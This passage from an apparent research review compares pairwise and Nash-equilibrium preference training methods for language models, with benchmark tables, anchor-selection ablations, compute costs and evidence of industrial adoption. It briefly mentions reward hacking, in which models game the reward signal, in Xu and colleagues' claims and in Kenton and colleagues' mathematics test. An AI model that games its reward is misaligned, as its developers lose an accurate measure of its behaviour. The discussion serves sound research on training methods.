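Here a is an anchor, a reference answer to the same prompt. It is the answer that an ordinary reward model scored highest among many sampled from the starting model. A language model read the new response and the anchor together and gave the probability that the new response was better, averaged over both orders of the pair.

The anchor is a fixed opponent, so this is not self-play. The experiment therefore tests whether comparisons make a better reward for PPO, but it doesn't test the Nash equilibrium as a training target.

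The main experiment used a 70-billion-parameter model developed at ByteDance. On internal tests, the overall score rose from 50.9 with PPO to 52.3 with Pairwise-RL. The public benchmarks, which test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and instruction following, gave these scores:

| Benchmark | PPO | Pairwise-RL |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 74.1 | 74.9 |
| C-Eval | 88.3 | 88.4 |
| KOR-Bench | 50.2 | 54.2 |
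| BBH | 90.5 | 90.0 |
| MATH | 82.5 | 82.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 47.4 | 45.9 |
| IFEval | 84.3 | 86.7 |
| GPQA | 52.1 | 55.1 |

The average rises by 1.1 points, from 71.2 to 72.3, with most of the gain on three of the eight benchmarks.

Pairwise-RL also had a better oracle. In tests on a smaller model, the pairwise oracle agreed with human choices 69.5% of the time on familiar kinds of data and 74.4% on unfamiliar prompts, compared with 65.8% and 70.9% for an ordinary reward model. PPO might have improved just as much with a more accurate reward model. A cleaner test would give PPO the win rate implied by the ordinary reward model, σ(r(x, y) − r(x, a)), which would change the form of the reward but not the oracle. Xu and colleagues include this formula in their method, but their comparison with PPO changes both the form of the reward and the oracle.

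They attribute the gains in reasoning to less reward hacking, but benchmark scores alone can't confirm this. They also chose a weak KL penalty of 0.001 because the pairwise oracle seemed robust to large changes in the policy. The same penalty could be too weak for PPO with an ordinary reward model, or it could have a different effect because reward scores and win rates are on different scales.

Details of the implementation made at least as much difference as the switch to comparisons. On a smaller model and a different set of internal tests, Xu and colleagues varied how they chose the anchor:

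| Anchor | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Worst of 5 answers | 40.1 |
| A single answer | 39.2 |
| Best of 5 | 40.7 |
| Best of 15 | 41.4 |
| Best of 30 | 41.7 |
| Best of 50 | 41.2 |

The anchor is a fixed opponent, so a stronger one leaves more room for improvement. Xu and colleagues suspect that the reward model's highest scores were no longer reliable beyond 30 answers. They attribute the poor result with a single answer to its uneven quality, which makes a win mean different things on different prompts.

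PPO training worked better when the baseline network received the anchor as input. Without the anchor, the average score across six categories of internal tests fell by about 2.2 points.

The other hybrids had mixed results. Most of Pref-GRPO's gain on images came with a new oracle, and pairwise judging sped up reward hacking in Kenton and colleagues' mathematics test.

### Computing cost

An update in the game does not have to take more compute than a reward-based one. The two differ mainly in how many responses the policy generates and how often the oracle evaluates them.

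| Method | Responses per prompt | Oracle calls per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with a reward model | 1 | 1 |
| Online DPO with a reward model | 2 | 2 |
| Nash-MD's policy gradient | 2, one of them from two models at once | 1, or 2 to cover both orders |
| SPPO | 5 | 10, or 20 to cover both orders |
| INPO | 8 | 11 |
| DNO | 5, plus 1 from the teacher | 1, covering all six |
| Pairwise-RL | 1, plus up to 50 beforehand to choose the anchor | 2, plus the scores for choosing the anchor |

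These are typical minimums, since a developer can sample more responses with any of the methods. Calls also differ greatly in how much computation they take. PairRM has only 0.4 billion parameters, so its ten comparisons in SPPO take roughly as much computation as scoring one response with an 8-billion-parameter reward model. A general-purpose judge such as GPT-4o takes far more computation per call.

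SPPO, INPO and DNO also avoid the extra network that PPO trains to supply a baseline, and they generate responses in large batches instead of during every update. But iterated DPO has the same advantages, so they don't come from treating training as a game. Liu and colleagues report that an iteration of COMAL uses the same amount of compute, to within a few percent, as an iteration of the other methods they tested.

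Tsai and colleagues give the most detailed account of the time and model calls required. In each of the three rounds, generating responses took three to four hours on four A100 graphics processors, rating took about two hours with parallel requests, and training took six to eight. The whole run took 35 to 45 hours and used about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o, half to write the teacher's responses and half to rate. Rating took only about a sixth of the time, but the calls might still make up most of the cost, depending on GPT-4o's price.

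### Adoption

These experiments give little sign that the methods are used outside research. SPPO, INPO, DNO and COMAL were all tested on open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. More than two years after DNO was published, Tsai and colleagues at Synopsys, a chip-design software company, found no public implementation of it and no earlier independent re-implementation.

Pairwise-RL is the closest to industrial use. Xu and colleagues trained one of ByteDance's own 70-billion-parameter models and generated half of the training responses with the sampling settings used in deployment. This suggests they had a product in mind, but it doesn't show that ByteDance released a model trained this way. Such a release would be evidence of demand only for pairwise rewards inside PPO, since Pairwise-RL does not look for a Nash equilibrium.
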